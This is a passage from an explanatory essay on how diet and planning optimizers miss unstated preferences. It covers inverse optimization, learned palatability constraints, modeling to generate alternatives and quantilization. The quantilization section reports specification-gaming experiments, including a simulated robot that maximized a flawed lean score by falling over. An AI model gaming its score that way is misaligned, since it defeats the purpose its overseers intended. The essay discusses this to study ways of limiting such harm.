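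The Uppsala trial shows one thing the optimization left out. The program cut hamburgers, meat patties and minced meat by 75 percent, the most it could. The meal planner thought the remaining amounts were too small to use and asked to drop all three. Because the program measured change from the old menu as a sum of percentage changes, keeping a quarter of the hamburgers counted as a smaller change than dropping them. But a school that serves hamburgers once a month can't serve them a quarter as often on a monthly menu.

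The Uppsala planner also kept meatballs at their old level because pupils loved them, and replaced the program's extra blood pudding with chicken sausage. These changes resemble Dantzig's patches, except that an expert made them before anyone tasted the food.

The program was largely responsible for finding menus that met more than 20 nutritional requirements with lower emissions. Its contribution to the pupils' acceptance of the meals is less clear. No trial served the program's menus unedited or tested whether a planner could meet the same targets without it. The program also had no model of what pupils liked, only the old menu and limits on how far each food could change.

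### How much the size of a change matters

The new menus may also have succeeded because they were similar to the old ones. In Lund, only about two dishes in ten were different. André and colleagues contrast this with Helsinki, where schools introduced a compulsory vegetarian day each week in 2011. Four months later, fewer pupils came to lunch on those days, and those who came took less food and wasted more. After nine months, only attendance was still lower.

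But schools in Ghent also introduced a weekly vegetarian day, and their pupils accepted it as readily as ordinary lunches. The Helsinki policy had followed a long argument in the media, so pupils may have been reacting to more than the food. The Swedish trials don't show that bigger changes simply do worse either, since the 40 percent cut in emissions did about as well as the 20 percent cut, although the two were tried in different towns.

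Bianchi, Huneau and colleagues (2018), in *A clear trade-off exists between the theoretical efficiency and acceptability*, compared smaller and larger changes more directly. They simulated ten successive changes to each of 344 French women's recorded diets, choosing at each step the change that most improved a 100-point score for nutrition in early pregnancy. They then asked pregnant women whether they might make some of these changes once a week.

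| Kind of change | Gain in nutrition score after ten changes | Chance that a woman would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat more or less of a food | 9.8 points | 30 to 78% |
| Replace a food with a similar one | 14.8 points | 11 to 35% |
| Replace a food with a less similar one | 23.9 points | 7 to 23% |

The changes that most improved the calculated diets were the ones women were least willing to make. This supports the common practice of penalizing unfamiliar foods, though the finding concerns what women intended to eat, not what they ate. Some changes in quantity were also more than twice as popular as others, a difference that a program misses if it accounts only for the kind of change.

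Even a change in quantity can be impractical. In *Perceptions of Tailored Dietary Advice to Improve the Nutrient Adequacy*, some pregnant women said they didn't know how much they ate because they had no kitchen scales. Eating 20 grams more of a food is a tiny change in a diet program, but these women couldn't tell whether they had made it. Others disliked being told to eat less of a food because it felt like being on a diet.

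### Knowing preferences without serving them

A trial at the University of Bristol isolated the effect of a preference model better than the Swedish trials did. In *Dish swap across a weekly menu can deliver health and sustainability gains*, Flynn, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) worked with a student residence canteen that served three main dishes each weekday evening. They kept all 15 dishes and their recipes and changed only which days the canteen served them.

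Suppose a student likes beef lasagna best, burgers second and bean chili third. If the canteen serves lasagna and chili on Monday and burgers on Tuesday, she eats beef twice. If it serves lasagna and burgers on Monday and chili on Tuesday, she eats lasagna and then chili. The canteen offers the same dishes either way, but in the second case she has to choose between the two beef dishes.

To find the best arrangement, the researchers showed 70 students pictures of every pair of dishes and asked which they would choose. A program used each student's resulting ranking to predict what they would eat under each of the 113,400 possible menus with a vegan dish every evening. It then chose the menu with the best combination of low emissions and low saturated fat.

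The researchers tried this with two weekly menus and counted about 5,000 meals. Emissions fell by 30.7 percent and saturated fat by 6.3 percent. The model predicted people's choices well, with correlations between predicted and actual choices of 0.74 and 0.91 for the rearranged weeks. Nobody changed the dishes themselves, so the preference model was probably responsible for most of the drop in emissions, although there was no control group and the data didn't allow a test of statistical significance.

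Student satisfaction fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.12 out of 4 for one menu and from 3.34 to 3.04 for the other. Flynn and colleagues caution that this was an imperfect measure, but the method would lead us to expect a small fall, since the student in the example loses her burger. The program used detailed data on students' preferences, but only to predict their behavior. Its objective included emissions and saturated fat but omitted how much students enjoyed dinner, even though the researchers had measured it.

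### Savings and sales

Hospitals began using menu-planning programs decades before these trials. Balintfy's CAMP (Computer Assisted Menu Planning) let dietitians plan meals interactively on a shared computer. Locks cites results showing that CAMP cut the cost of raw food by 9 to 34 percent while meeting all nutritional needs.

These savings are evidence about what hospitals bought, but they don't show what patients ate, since a hospital can also save money with meals that patients send back. The dietitians could presumably reject a bad menu before it reached the wards. That makes it more likely that the meals were decent, but harder to credit the program for their quality.

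Patients who dislike a meal can leave it on the tray. People who receive food aid can sell it, and many sell part of their rations, but they may do so for reasons other than disliking the food. Suppose a ration of flour, beans and oil exactly meets a family's nutritional needs, and the family has no other income. The family may like beans but sell some to buy firewood, because it can't cook the rest without fuel. It will then have less food than it needs because the ration's planners left out a constraint, the need for fuel, rather than a food preference.

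If the family instead trades its beans for a smaller amount of rice, dislike is a more likely explanation. But rice also cooks faster, so a fuel shortage could lead to the same trade. An aid agency could learn more by giving some families a little cash with the ration. Families that then stopped selling beans had probably needed the money, while those that kept trading them for rice, even with enough cash for fuel, probably preferred rice. Some families might sell and trade fewer beans because they had needed money and also disliked beans.

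## Inferring hidden limits from past choices

An aid agency that sees families trade beans for rice has to infer from the trade what they wanted or lacked. *Inverse optimization* does this mathematically. It starts with plans people have already chosen and looks for an objective, or a set of constraints, that would explain them.

Studying past choices is an attractive way to find unstated constraints, because people obey these constraints when they shop and cook, even if they would never think to mention them.

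### Finding an unknown objective

Suppose an analyst knows the prices and nutritional requirements in the invented shop and sees the man buy 622 grams of flour and 111 grams of chicken a day. Flour and beans would be cheaper, so he must get something from chicken besides nutrients. If chicken is the only food he has feelings about, the pleasure he gets from 100 grams must be worth between 58 and 74 cents to him, because any other value would lead to a different plan.

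His purchases can't narrow the range further, because every value in it leads to the same plan. Still more explanations are possible if he also likes or dislikes beans. A man who values 100 grams of chicken at only 56 cents, but would pay 2 cents to avoid 100 grams of beans, buys exactly the same food.

Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2020), in *Inverse Learning*, prove a general version of this for linear programs. When the program minimizes cost, a plan is optimal for every list of costs *c* that has the form:

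$$c = \sum_{t \in T} \lambda_t a_t, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0$$

Here *T* is the set of binding constraints, and *a* lists the coefficients of one constraint, such as the protein content of each food. The weights *λ* are possible shadow prices. Many different weights are usually possible, so many objectives explain the same plan.

In real food records, people eat differently from day to day and often break nutritional guidelines, so no single objective makes all their days optimal. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore looked for the diet closest to the records among the diets that are optimal for some objective. They used 460 daily records from 230 women aged 51 or over with high blood pressure, and took the constraints from DASH, a diet that doctors recommend to lower blood pressure.

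They also made the diet progressively stricter. At first it had to meet the healthiest limit for at least one of four nutrients, and eventually for all four. These limits were the least sodium, saturated fat and cholesterol and the most fiber that the constraints allowed. The average distance from the records rose only from 18.4 to 19.2. But one diet for 230 women will be far from most of their records whatever it contains, so the small increase may not mean that the women would sacrifice little by eating the healthier diet.

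In *You Are What You Eat*, Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi (2022) infer a separate objective for each group of similar eaters. Their method sorts people into groups and finds each group a diet that meets the DASH limits and is optimal for some objective. It then moves each person to the group whose diet is closest to their own, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

They tested the new method on records from 900 patients. An ordinary clustering method, which ignores the DASH limits, reproduced each group's habits, including too much sodium and too little fiber. The new method recommended more fruit and seeds and less cheese, cream and dressing, and its diets were only somewhat further from what people already ate.

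### Finding unknown constraints

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, assume instead that the analyst knows the objective and has to find the constraints. Their examples include a near-vegetarian who limits meat to a few servings a week and someone who eats less dairy with certain vegetables.

Let *x*¹ to *x*ᴷ be the person's past diets, and let *x*⁰ be the one that scores best on the known objective. Each inferred constraint has a list of coefficients *a* and a threshold *b*. The method solves:

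$$\text{minimize } F(A, b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot x^k \ge b_i \ \text{ for all } i, k, \qquad x^0 \text{ is optimal}, \qquad \lVert a_i \rVert = 1$$

The inferred constraints must allow every past diet, since the person ate it. They must also make the best past diet optimal, on the assumption that the person would have eaten a better one if it had been acceptable. Fixing the size of a constraint's coefficients keeps them from all being zero, which would leave the constraint empty. The *loss function*, *F*, determines which of the remaining sets of constraints is chosen.

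Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh show that a single extra constraint is enough to make the best past diet optimal. If the objective is cost, this constraint excludes any diet cheaper than the cheapest day on record. The program then only has to find constraints that allow every past diet.

This shortcut also shows that the program can never recommend a diet that scores better than the person's own best day, so an analyst with the same objective could just tell the person to repeat that day. The inferred constraints are more useful for judging a new diet or for planning with a different objective.

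Many sets of constraints fit the same records. The smallest region that fits is the *convex hull* of the past diets, which contains those diets and every blend of them. The largest contains every diet that meets the known requirements and scores no better than the best past diet. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove that infinitely many regions lie between these two.

The differences can matter a great deal. Suppose the man in the shop has always eaten at least 60 grams of chicken a day and never more than 573 grams of flour or 80 grams of beans. His cheapest day contained exactly those amounts and cost $1.21. He may insist on 60 grams of chicken, or he may have no interest in chicken but refuse to eat any more flour or beans. Either explanation makes that day's diet optimal.

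If the shop then starts selling lentils at 23 cents per 100 grams, a man who insists on chicken will keep buying it, but one who was only tired of flour and beans can replace the chicken with lentils and pay about 88 cents a day.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh offer several loss functions for choosing between such explanations. One keeps the constraints as close as possible to the analyst's initial guess. This works badly if the guess is much too loose, because the guess already allows every past diet and the method returns it unchanged. Another minimizes the total distance between the constraints and the past diets. In a small example with 19 points, it produced the same constraint six times and left the region open on the other sides. Others spread the constraints more evenly around the data, or make each past diet lie close to at least one constraint.

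These are all choices about the shape of a region. None uses any information about why the man ate what he did.

### A hundred days of eating

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh tested their method on 100 daily records covering 26 foods. They set eight constraints themselves, such as a minimum for fiber and a maximum for cholesterol, and had the method infer another 30. They then planned one diet that maximized protein and another that minimized sodium.

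With only the eight known constraints, the results resembled Dantzig's menus. The high-protein diet had more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage a day, and the low-sodium diet had three foods, with large amounts of fruit. Adding the inferred constraints brought the amounts closer to normal and raised the number of foods in the low-sodium diet to six.

| Objective | Average distance from past diets, known constraints only | With 30 inferred constraints |
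|---|---|---|
| Maximize protein | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Minimize sodium | 19.0 | 14.5 |

The distance is the difference in servings, added up over all 26 foods. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh conclude that the new diets are more palatable, but the distances show only that they are more like past diets. Even that similarity was expected, because the method had fitted its constraints around the same 100 days. It would have been better to leave some days out of the fitting and check whether the constraints allowed them, or to ask someone to rate the diets.

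It isn't clear whose tastes the constraints represent. The paper describes the records as one dieter's, but they come from a national survey that records two days per person, so they were probably pooled from at least 50 people. If so, the method had to allow blends of different people's diets, such as a vegetarian's and a steak eater's, and the 30 constraints may not describe any one person's tastes.

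Blends can be a problem for one person too. Someone who has cereal with milk on some mornings and toast with orange juice on others may not want half of each. Any set of linear constraints that allows both breakfasts also allows the mixture.

### Predicting palatability

If people have rated enough diets, an analyst can train a model to predict the rating of a new one and then require a minimum predicted rating. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) tests this on a simplified planning problem from the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency. The program chose daily rations for people in Syria from 25 foods. It minimized the cost of buying and transporting the food, subject to nutritional requirements and a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

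An earlier version of the planning model had used rules that nutrition experts helped to write. Maragno and colleagues wanted to learn palatability from local people's opinions instead, but they didn't have any, so they simulated 121,589 baskets of food and scored them with a formula. The formula sorts the foods into five groups and measures how far each group's total is from the middle of an acceptable range:

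$$\text{distance from ideal} = \sqrt{\sum_{g} \big(\gamma_g (x_g - m_g)\big)^2}$$

Here *x* is the amount of a food group, *m* is the middle of its range, and *γ* adjusts for the width of the range. Maragno and colleagues then rescaled the result so that 1 is a perfect basket and 0 is an inedible one.

The formula is a crude description of taste. The range for meat, fish and dairy is 0 to 60 grams, so the formula treats 30 grams as ideal and 60 grams as exactly as bad as none. One example basket contains 34 grams of dried milk and 17 grams of meat, and leaving out the meat would improve its palatability score. Replacing a mixture of grains with the same weight of plain maize meal would not change the score.

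One advantage of a simulated score is that the researchers could check the program's choices against the "true" palatability. They trained six kinds of model and compared their squared errors on ordinary baskets with their errors on the baskets the optimizer chose.

| Model | Error in validation | Error on chosen baskets | Error on chosen baskets near known data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
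| Support vector machine | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, did very well in validation. Its squared error was 0.006, so its predictions were typically off by about 0.08. On the baskets the optimizer chose, they were off by about 0.5, half the scale, so a basket that barely met the minimum predicted score of 0.5 could easily have been inedible.

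### Why the optimizer finds the mistakes

Suppose there are 10,000 cheap baskets, all with a true score of 0.2, and every palatable basket costs more. A model predicts the scores of 9,990 cheap baskets almost perfectly but scores the other ten above 0.5. Testing it on randomly chosen cheap baskets would reveal about one serious mistake per thousand.

The optimizer selects the cheapest basket with a predicted score of at least 0.5. The only cheap baskets that qualify are the ten mistakes, so it always selects one of them. Reducing the mistakes from ten to one wouldn't help, because the optimizer would select the remaining one. This may be why gradient boosting was much more accurate than linear regression in validation but about equally bad after optimization.

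Mistakes are also likely to be larger for the baskets an optimizer selects, because optimal plans tend to be extreme and a model has few or no extreme baskets to learn from. A decision tree, for instance, gives the same score to every basket beyond its last dividing line. If the line for beans is at 90 grams, a basket with 600 grams of beans can get the same score as one with 100.

The wrong water content for vinegar had the same effect on Dantzig's first menu. A trained model can have many such errors, and nobody can find them by reading through a list.

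### Staying where the model has evidence

Maragno and colleagues' remedy was a *trust region*, a set of plans for which they had reason to trust the model's predictions. They used the convex hull of the baskets in their data, so an acceptable basket *x* had to be a weighted average of known baskets:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i \hat{x}_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

This reduced the error for gradient boosting from 0.250 to 0.017 (last column of the table). The average time to find a basket rose from half a second to a minute, which is a short wait for a plan that will feed people for a month.

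Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's smallest region is also a convex hull, but it serves a different purpose. It contains blends of diets that somebody chose to eat. The hull of the simulated baskets includes many unpalatable ones, because the model must be trained on bad examples as well as good ones. A basket inside that hull is therefore similar to the training data, but not necessarily palatable.

A trust region excludes good plans that are unfamiliar. If no basket in the data contains more than 75 grams of chickpeas, the program can't recommend 80, however much people would like them. Keeping a plan close to the observed diet has the same drawback.

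Maragno and colleagues relaxed the limit by allowing baskets slightly outside the hull. In a simplified version of the problem, costs fell as they widened the region, but true palatability stayed around the required 0.5 only while the extra distance was below about 0.25 on their scale. An analyst with real ratings couldn't find that threshold without giving people the new baskets to rate.

They also made the region smaller by dividing the data into up to 50 clusters of similar baskets and allowing blends only within a cluster, which excludes mixtures unlike anything in the data. With 50 clusters, the cost rose by less than 0.25 percent on average.

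Their other case study, on chemotherapy, shows that a trust region can supply many unstated constraints. They used data from 495 groups of patients in clinical trials to design drug combinations for stomach cancer. Doctors would find it hard to write down everything that makes a treatment reasonable, but the hull excluded doses outside the range in past trials and combinations that nobody had tried. It also ensured that a drug had a dose of zero if it wasn't part of the treatment. But new trials are partly meant to test untried combinations, and some that the hull excluded might have been better.

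### Safety margins

Another way to guard against a model's mistakes is to train several models and require most of them to agree. Maragno and colleagues trained 25 decision trees on different random samples. Requiring all 25, instead of only half, to predict a score of at least 0.5 raised true palatability by 11.3 percent and cost by 2.5 percent. This helps when the trees make different mistakes, but a mistake they share can still go undetected.

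Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, add a safety margin to a single model instead. They keep some data out of training and use it to measure how wrong the model tends to be. For a numerical rating with a minimum of 0.5, the program then requires:

$$\hat{h}(x) - q\,\hat{u}(x) \ge 0.5$$

*ĥ* is the predicted rating and *û* is an estimate of the model's error for that basket. The multiplier *q* is just large enough for the margin to cover, say, 90 percent of the errors in the held-out data. If the margin for a basket is 0.12, its predicted rating must be at least 0.62.

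They tested a version of this on food baskets in four categories, from bad to very good, and allowed only good or very good ones. Theirs was the only method compared in which at least 90 percent of the chosen baskets were actually acceptable. Costs differed between methods by only about 1 percent.

Ovalle and colleagues also prove a 90 percent guarantee, but it assumes that among baskets of the same true quality, passing the test is unrelated to whether the margin was large enough. They think this assumption is reasonable but acknowledge that it could fail if the program tends to select baskets whose margins are too small. Optimization gives some reason to worry about this, since a bad basket can pass only when its margin is too small. The margins can also become so wide that no basket passes.

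### Nobody tasted the food

The inverse optimization studies measured distance from past diets and compliance with nutritional limits, while the food basket studies used simulated scores. None of these experiments used a real person's rating of a diet.

Later papers make the simulated baskets sound more like real evidence than they are. Turner, Chmiela and colleagues (2023), in *PySCIPOPT-ML*, base a food basket problem on them and include it in a library of test problems that they describe as using real-world data. Ovalle and colleagues write that the palatability scores come from past baskets and community feedback. They trained a neural network on 5,000 of the simulated baskets and treated its predictions as the truth. Their success rate therefore measures agreement with a network that imitates a formula derived from experts' suggestions about what people like.

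The procedure would be the same with survey data, as Maragno and colleagues point out, but the results would probably be worse. A model can closely approximate a formula that always gives the same basket the same score. People are less consistent, as the soldiers who rated their rations several times showed, so no model could predict their ratings with an error of 0.001.

### What a missing food means

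A more basic difficulty, the *identification problem*, would remain even with better data. Several explanations can fit the same choices perfectly, and more records of the same kind won't show which is right. Foods that a person never eats are the clearest example. Suppose the man in the shop has bought flour and beans every day for a year but never chicken.

| Why he never eats chicken | What a good plan would do |
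|---|---|
| He dislikes it | Leave it out |
| He can't afford it | Include it if the price falls or he has more money |
| His shop doesn't usually sell it | Include it when he can buy it |
| He has never tried it | Suggest a small amount |

The records are identical in all four cases. The smallest region that fits them excludes chicken, because a blend of days without chicken contains none, while the largest adds no inferred limit on chicken. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh didn't face this problem in their test, because each of the 26 foods had been eaten at least once.

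The same uncertainty affects foods that people do eat. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh had to assume an objective in order to infer constraints, but the people in the survey were surely not all trying to maximize their protein or minimize their sodium. The 30 inferred constraints therefore had to account for everything else that influenced those people, including taste, price and habit. The method can't distinguish someone who prefers bread to sausage from someone with a firm limit on sausage. The person who prefers bread might happily switch to sausage if bread became expensive, but the program would treat the limit as absolute.

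Inferring the objective instead requires the analyst to know the constraints. If the analyst leaves out the man's budget, the man will seem to have eaten flour and beans for a year because he loves them. Treating both the objective and the constraints as unknown doesn't help, because a suitable combination of the two can make almost any choice optimal. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh describe how to extend their method to this case but expect the extension to have limited practical use.

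Changes in circumstances can rule out some explanations. If chicken fell in price from 80 cents to 20, it would be part of the cheapest plan even for a man who got no pleasure from it. If he then started buying it, the old price had probably been the obstacle. If he still didn't buy it, he might dislike it, have nowhere to get it, or never have thought of trying it. To learn more, the analyst would have to ask him or wait for another change.

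## Offering several nearly optimal plans

If an analyst can't tell from the man's purchases what he wants, the analyst can still show him several near-optimal plans and let him choose. A *near-optimal plan* meets every constraint and scores only slightly worse than the optimum.

Suppose 100 adequate diets cost within a few cents of each other but differ in taste, cooking time and other things the program ignores. If those things are unrelated to cost, the cheapest diet has only a 1 in 100 chance of also being the one a person likes best. Switching to the favorite would cost a few cents at most.

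### How much more the favorite can cost

People often have to pay more for what they like, so the man's favorite plan may cost a good deal more than the cheapest one. But the extra cost can't exceed what the extra pleasure is worth to him, or the cheapest plan would be better for him overall. In the invented shop, the cheapest plan costs 86.5 cents a day, so a 10 percent allowance is 8.7 cents. If the omitted preference is worth no more than that to him, his favorite is within the allowance.

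Plans that cost up to 10 percent more than the cheapest can accommodate a mild preference about beans, since the man can eat anything from none to about 260 grams a day. But he can have at most 15 grams of chicken, because every 100 grams adds 58 cents to the bill. If he values chicken at 65 cents per 100 grams, his best plan costs 75 percent more than the cheapest, so a list of plans within 10 percent won't include anything like it.

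Bad data can also ruin every plan on the list. Dantzig's first menu contained 500 gallons of vinegar, which accounted for nearly all of its score. Unless his data had another error as large, every menu within 10 percent of that score would have contained hundreds of gallons of vinegar.

The man must also be able to recognize the better plan, and he can't taste a missing vitamin.

### Near-ties in Locks's search

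Locks's month-long diets consist of whole servings, and the search for the cheapest ones showed how little competing diets can differ in cost. The computer used branch and bound, a method that first solves the problem with fractional servings allowed. If the answer has 3.4 servings of a food, the method splits the problem into two branches, one with at most three servings and one with at least four. It can drop a branch if the cheapest fractional diet there costs more than a whole-serving diet it has already found.

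After about 75,000 of these steps and eight hours of computer time, spread over several attempts, the searches hadn't finished. Locks explained that the problem was large and that a very large number of diets cost almost the same, so the computer could rule out few branches. More searching could have saved little money, because the subsistence diet cost only 10 cents a month more than its cheapest fractional counterpart, and the palatable diet only 1 cent more.

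Locks found this encouraging because dietitians could choose among the near-ties to suit local tastes. How useful that choice is depends on how much the near-ties differ. The subsistence diet has 88 servings of vanilla wafers a month and one of lemon snaps. Replacing the lemon snaps with another serving of vanilla wafers would technically make a new diet, but the man eating it would hardly notice the change.

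### Searching for plans that differ

Public planners had a similar problem with least-cost models. In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), Brill argued that these models omit important parts of a planning problem, so the best plan may be one that the model ranks as inferior. He wanted planners to use optimization to generate alternatives instead of "the answer". Brill, Chang and Hopkins then described a way to do this in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982), which gave the approach its name. They illustrated their method, called Hop, Skip, and Jump, with a land use plan. For diets, it works like this:

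1. Find the cheapest plan and its cost, *z*\*.
2. Choose a cost allowance *r*, such as 10 percent.
3. List every food used in the plans found so far. Among the plans within the allowance, find the one that uses the least of those foods.
4. Add the new plan's foods to the list and repeat step 3. Stop when there are enough plans or when the search stops finding new foods.

If *K* is the list of foods already used, step 3 solves:

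$$\text{minimize } \sum_{i \in K} x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le (1 + r)\, z^*$$

along with the nutritional requirements.

Willis and Petraglia tried this on Stigler's 77 foods in a paper also called *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1987), measuring each food by the money spent on it. The table shows the first alternative they found at several allowances.

| Allowance | Cost per day | Foods |
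|---|---|---|
| None | 10.86¢ | Wheat flour, navy beans, cabbage, spinach, beef liver |
| 2% | 11.07¢ | Wheat flour, navy beans, cabbage, spinach, evaporated milk, lard |
| 10% | 11.90¢ | Wheat flour, corn meal, cabbage, spinach, evaporated milk, lard |
| 20% | 13.00¢ | Wheat flour, corn meal, potatoes, sweet potatoes, lima beans, evaporated milk |
| 40% | 15.20¢ | Corn meal, potatoes, sweet potatoes, lima beans, evaporated milk, peanut butter |

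At 1939 prices, a man who was sick of beans could have stopped eating them for about $3.80 extra a year. Avoiding all five of the original foods would have cost about $16 extra a year.

Willis and Petraglia also generated six successive alternatives at each of two allowances. With the 2 percent allowance, later plans soon added little that was new, and foods from earlier plans made up 95 percent of the sixth plan's cost. With the 10 percent allowance, that share was 82 percent, and the six plans and the optimum together contained 17 different foods.

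By blending these plans, the man could eat all 17 foods without exceeding the 10 percent allowance, even though each plan has only five or six.

However, all six alternatives within 10 percent contain wheat flour, as do 18 others that Willis and Petraglia generated with random objectives. If the man has celiac disease, the wheat makes every plan on the list harmful to him. A cheap plan without wheat might still exist, since the search minimized all the earlier foods together rather than flour alone. Willis and Petraglia also did not ask anyone to choose among the diets, so their results show how much variety the money buys but not whether people would like it.

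Hop, Skip, and Jump finds one plan at a time, so the later plans depend on the earlier ones. In *Computing diverse solutions to optimization problems*, Malaguti, Monaci and Paronuzzi (2026) instead choose a whole set of near-optimal plans that maximizes the total distance between all pairs. Total distance can be a misleading measure of variety, though. Suppose an analyst wants four plans that differ only in beans, with amounts from 0 to 260 grams. Two plans with no beans and two with 260 grams give the man only two distinct choices, yet their total distance is 1,040 grams, compared with about 867 for four evenly spaced plans.

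### Energy plans

Before 1990, Willis and Petraglia urged economists to adopt the method, but energy planners have taken it up much more widely. They face omitted preferences on a large scale, since a least-cost model may recommend wind farms or power lines that local people will oppose. *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites research by Neumann and Brown, who found that near-optimal renewable power systems for Europe use diverse technologies. Governments would therefore have considerable freedom to accommodate local objections.

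The size of the allowance matters here too. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses 10 percent. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, tested several allowances on an industrial energy system in Germany, where future energy and carbon prices are uncertain. They measured each plan's *regret*, the percentage by which it costs more than the best plan for a given future. A plan's regret had to stay within the allowance in every future they considered.

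The safest plan had a regret of at most 2.2 percent, so the allowance could not be smaller than that. With an allowance of 3.5 percent, the range of possible sizes for each kind of equipment was already, on average, about 60 percent as wide as with 10 percent. Most of the freedom to vary the sizes therefore came from the first small increase in cost.

But much of that freedom was to build surplus equipment that would mostly stand idle. Any cost allowance has this problem, because it admits plans that spend the extra money on things that aren't needed. In a diet program without upper limits, for example, the cheapest diet plus a few extra potatoes is a near-optimal plan.

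### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

These methods rely on somebody to make the final choice, so an AI system that acts without asking needs another way to avoid strange optima. *Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the system choose at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests that the ordinary actions could be those a human would likely take.

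For a diet, the ordinary actions might be the adequate diets that people eat. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would rank them by cost and pick one at random from the cheapest tenth. This differs from picking a plan that costs within 10 percent of the optimum, because the cheapest tenth of ordinary diets might all cost several times as much as flour and beans. None of them would include 500 gallons of vinegar, because nobody consumes that much.

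Taylor proved a limit on the harm from anything the score leaves out. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under ordinary behavior and *Q*(*a*) its probability under quantilization. Plans in the best fraction *q* become at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others are never chosen, so *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the hidden harm of a plan and is never negative, then:

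$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behavior. Suppose one ordinary diet in 1,000 is dangerous for a reason that nobody wrote down, and it is also the cheapest. Someone who picks an ordinary diet at random has a 0.1 percent chance of getting it. The quantilizer has a 1 percent chance, and a program that minimizes cost is certain to choose it.

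The limit is useful only if ordinary behavior is fairly safe. Multiplying a small risk by ten may be acceptable for an upset stomach, but probably isn't for a nuclear accident.

Hidden benefits can also break the guarantee. Suppose half of ordinary diets do some hidden harm and the other half do an equal amount of hidden good, so that the average harm is zero. If the cheapest tenth are all harmful, the quantilizer does harm, although ten times zero is zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of limited size. If no plan's hidden benefit is greater than *m*, then *h* + *m* is never negative, and applying the same argument to it gives:

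$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h] + \frac{1-q}{q}\,m$$

If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, Carey shows that only imitating ordinary behavior exactly keeps a guarantee.

Repetition is another difficulty, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose people eat mostly beans on one day in ten, and those are their cheapest days. A quantilizer that chooses each day separately with *q* = 0.1 will serve beans every day, though almost nobody eats that way for a month. The analyst could instead have the quantilizer choose a whole month's diet from those people ordinarily eat.

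Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using recordings of people playing them and a deliberately flawed score. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize the score in all three games. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1 percent of recordings. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

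Instead of drawing a plan at random, an analyst could penalize unusual plans, as diet researchers do. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey explains that a program with such a penalty still selects a single plan, which might have a serious hidden fault. Random choice limits the chance of picking any particular plan. But it doesn't reveal what the man wants, so he may get a safe, ordinary diet that he dislikes.

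### Who picks the alternatives

Letting him choose gives him a better chance of getting what he wants, but also more work. Six diets with six foods each fit on one page, whereas six versions of Locks's palatable diet would have about 400 entries. Willis and Petraglia worried about overloading people and suggested sorting many plans into groups and showing one from each. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, report experimental evidence that people make better decisions with a few different alternatives than with a set of similar ones, so a short list can be worth reading if its plans really differ.

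Whoever makes the list still has a lot of influence over what the man chooses. An analyst who wants him to choose flour and beans can list that diet with two worse ones. Even an honest analyst has to decide what counts as different. Hop, Skip, and Jump would count lentils as a new food even for a man who can't digest legumes. If he has little time to cook, the analyst should vary the preparation time instead.

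This partly brings back the original problem, because the analyst must guess what he might care about. But the guess is easier, because the analyst needs only a list of things that might matter, without knowing how much each one matters or even which way his preference goes.

Energy researchers have tried to involve people earlier. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) uses stakeholders' own objectives to guide which plans the model generates. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2025) let people explore a provisional set of plans, infer their preferences from what they do, and then search for more plans that fit. In a test on Portugal's energy system, the method produced more plans that matched the preferences, and the results suggested that it could help people reach a consensus. But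 the test was synthetic, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with real people.

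## How AI advisers can find out what was left unsaid

An adviser that can talk to the man in the invented shop can ask him what he wants instead of guessing from his receipts or from which plan he picks off a list. Unlike a linear program, a language model can do this and also has a lot of information about how people cook and eat.

The linear program is more dependable in one respect, though, because it applies every constraint it contains, whereas a language model can overlook a limit that the person has plainly stated. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 500 everyday choices between two options, with the deciding fact included in the prompt. Error rates were 3.6 percent for a Gemini model, 8.8 percent for a GPT model, 16.2 percent for a Claude model and 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-chat. The paper attributes the errors to models sometimes following a familiar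 association instead of the stated fact.

### What a question is worth

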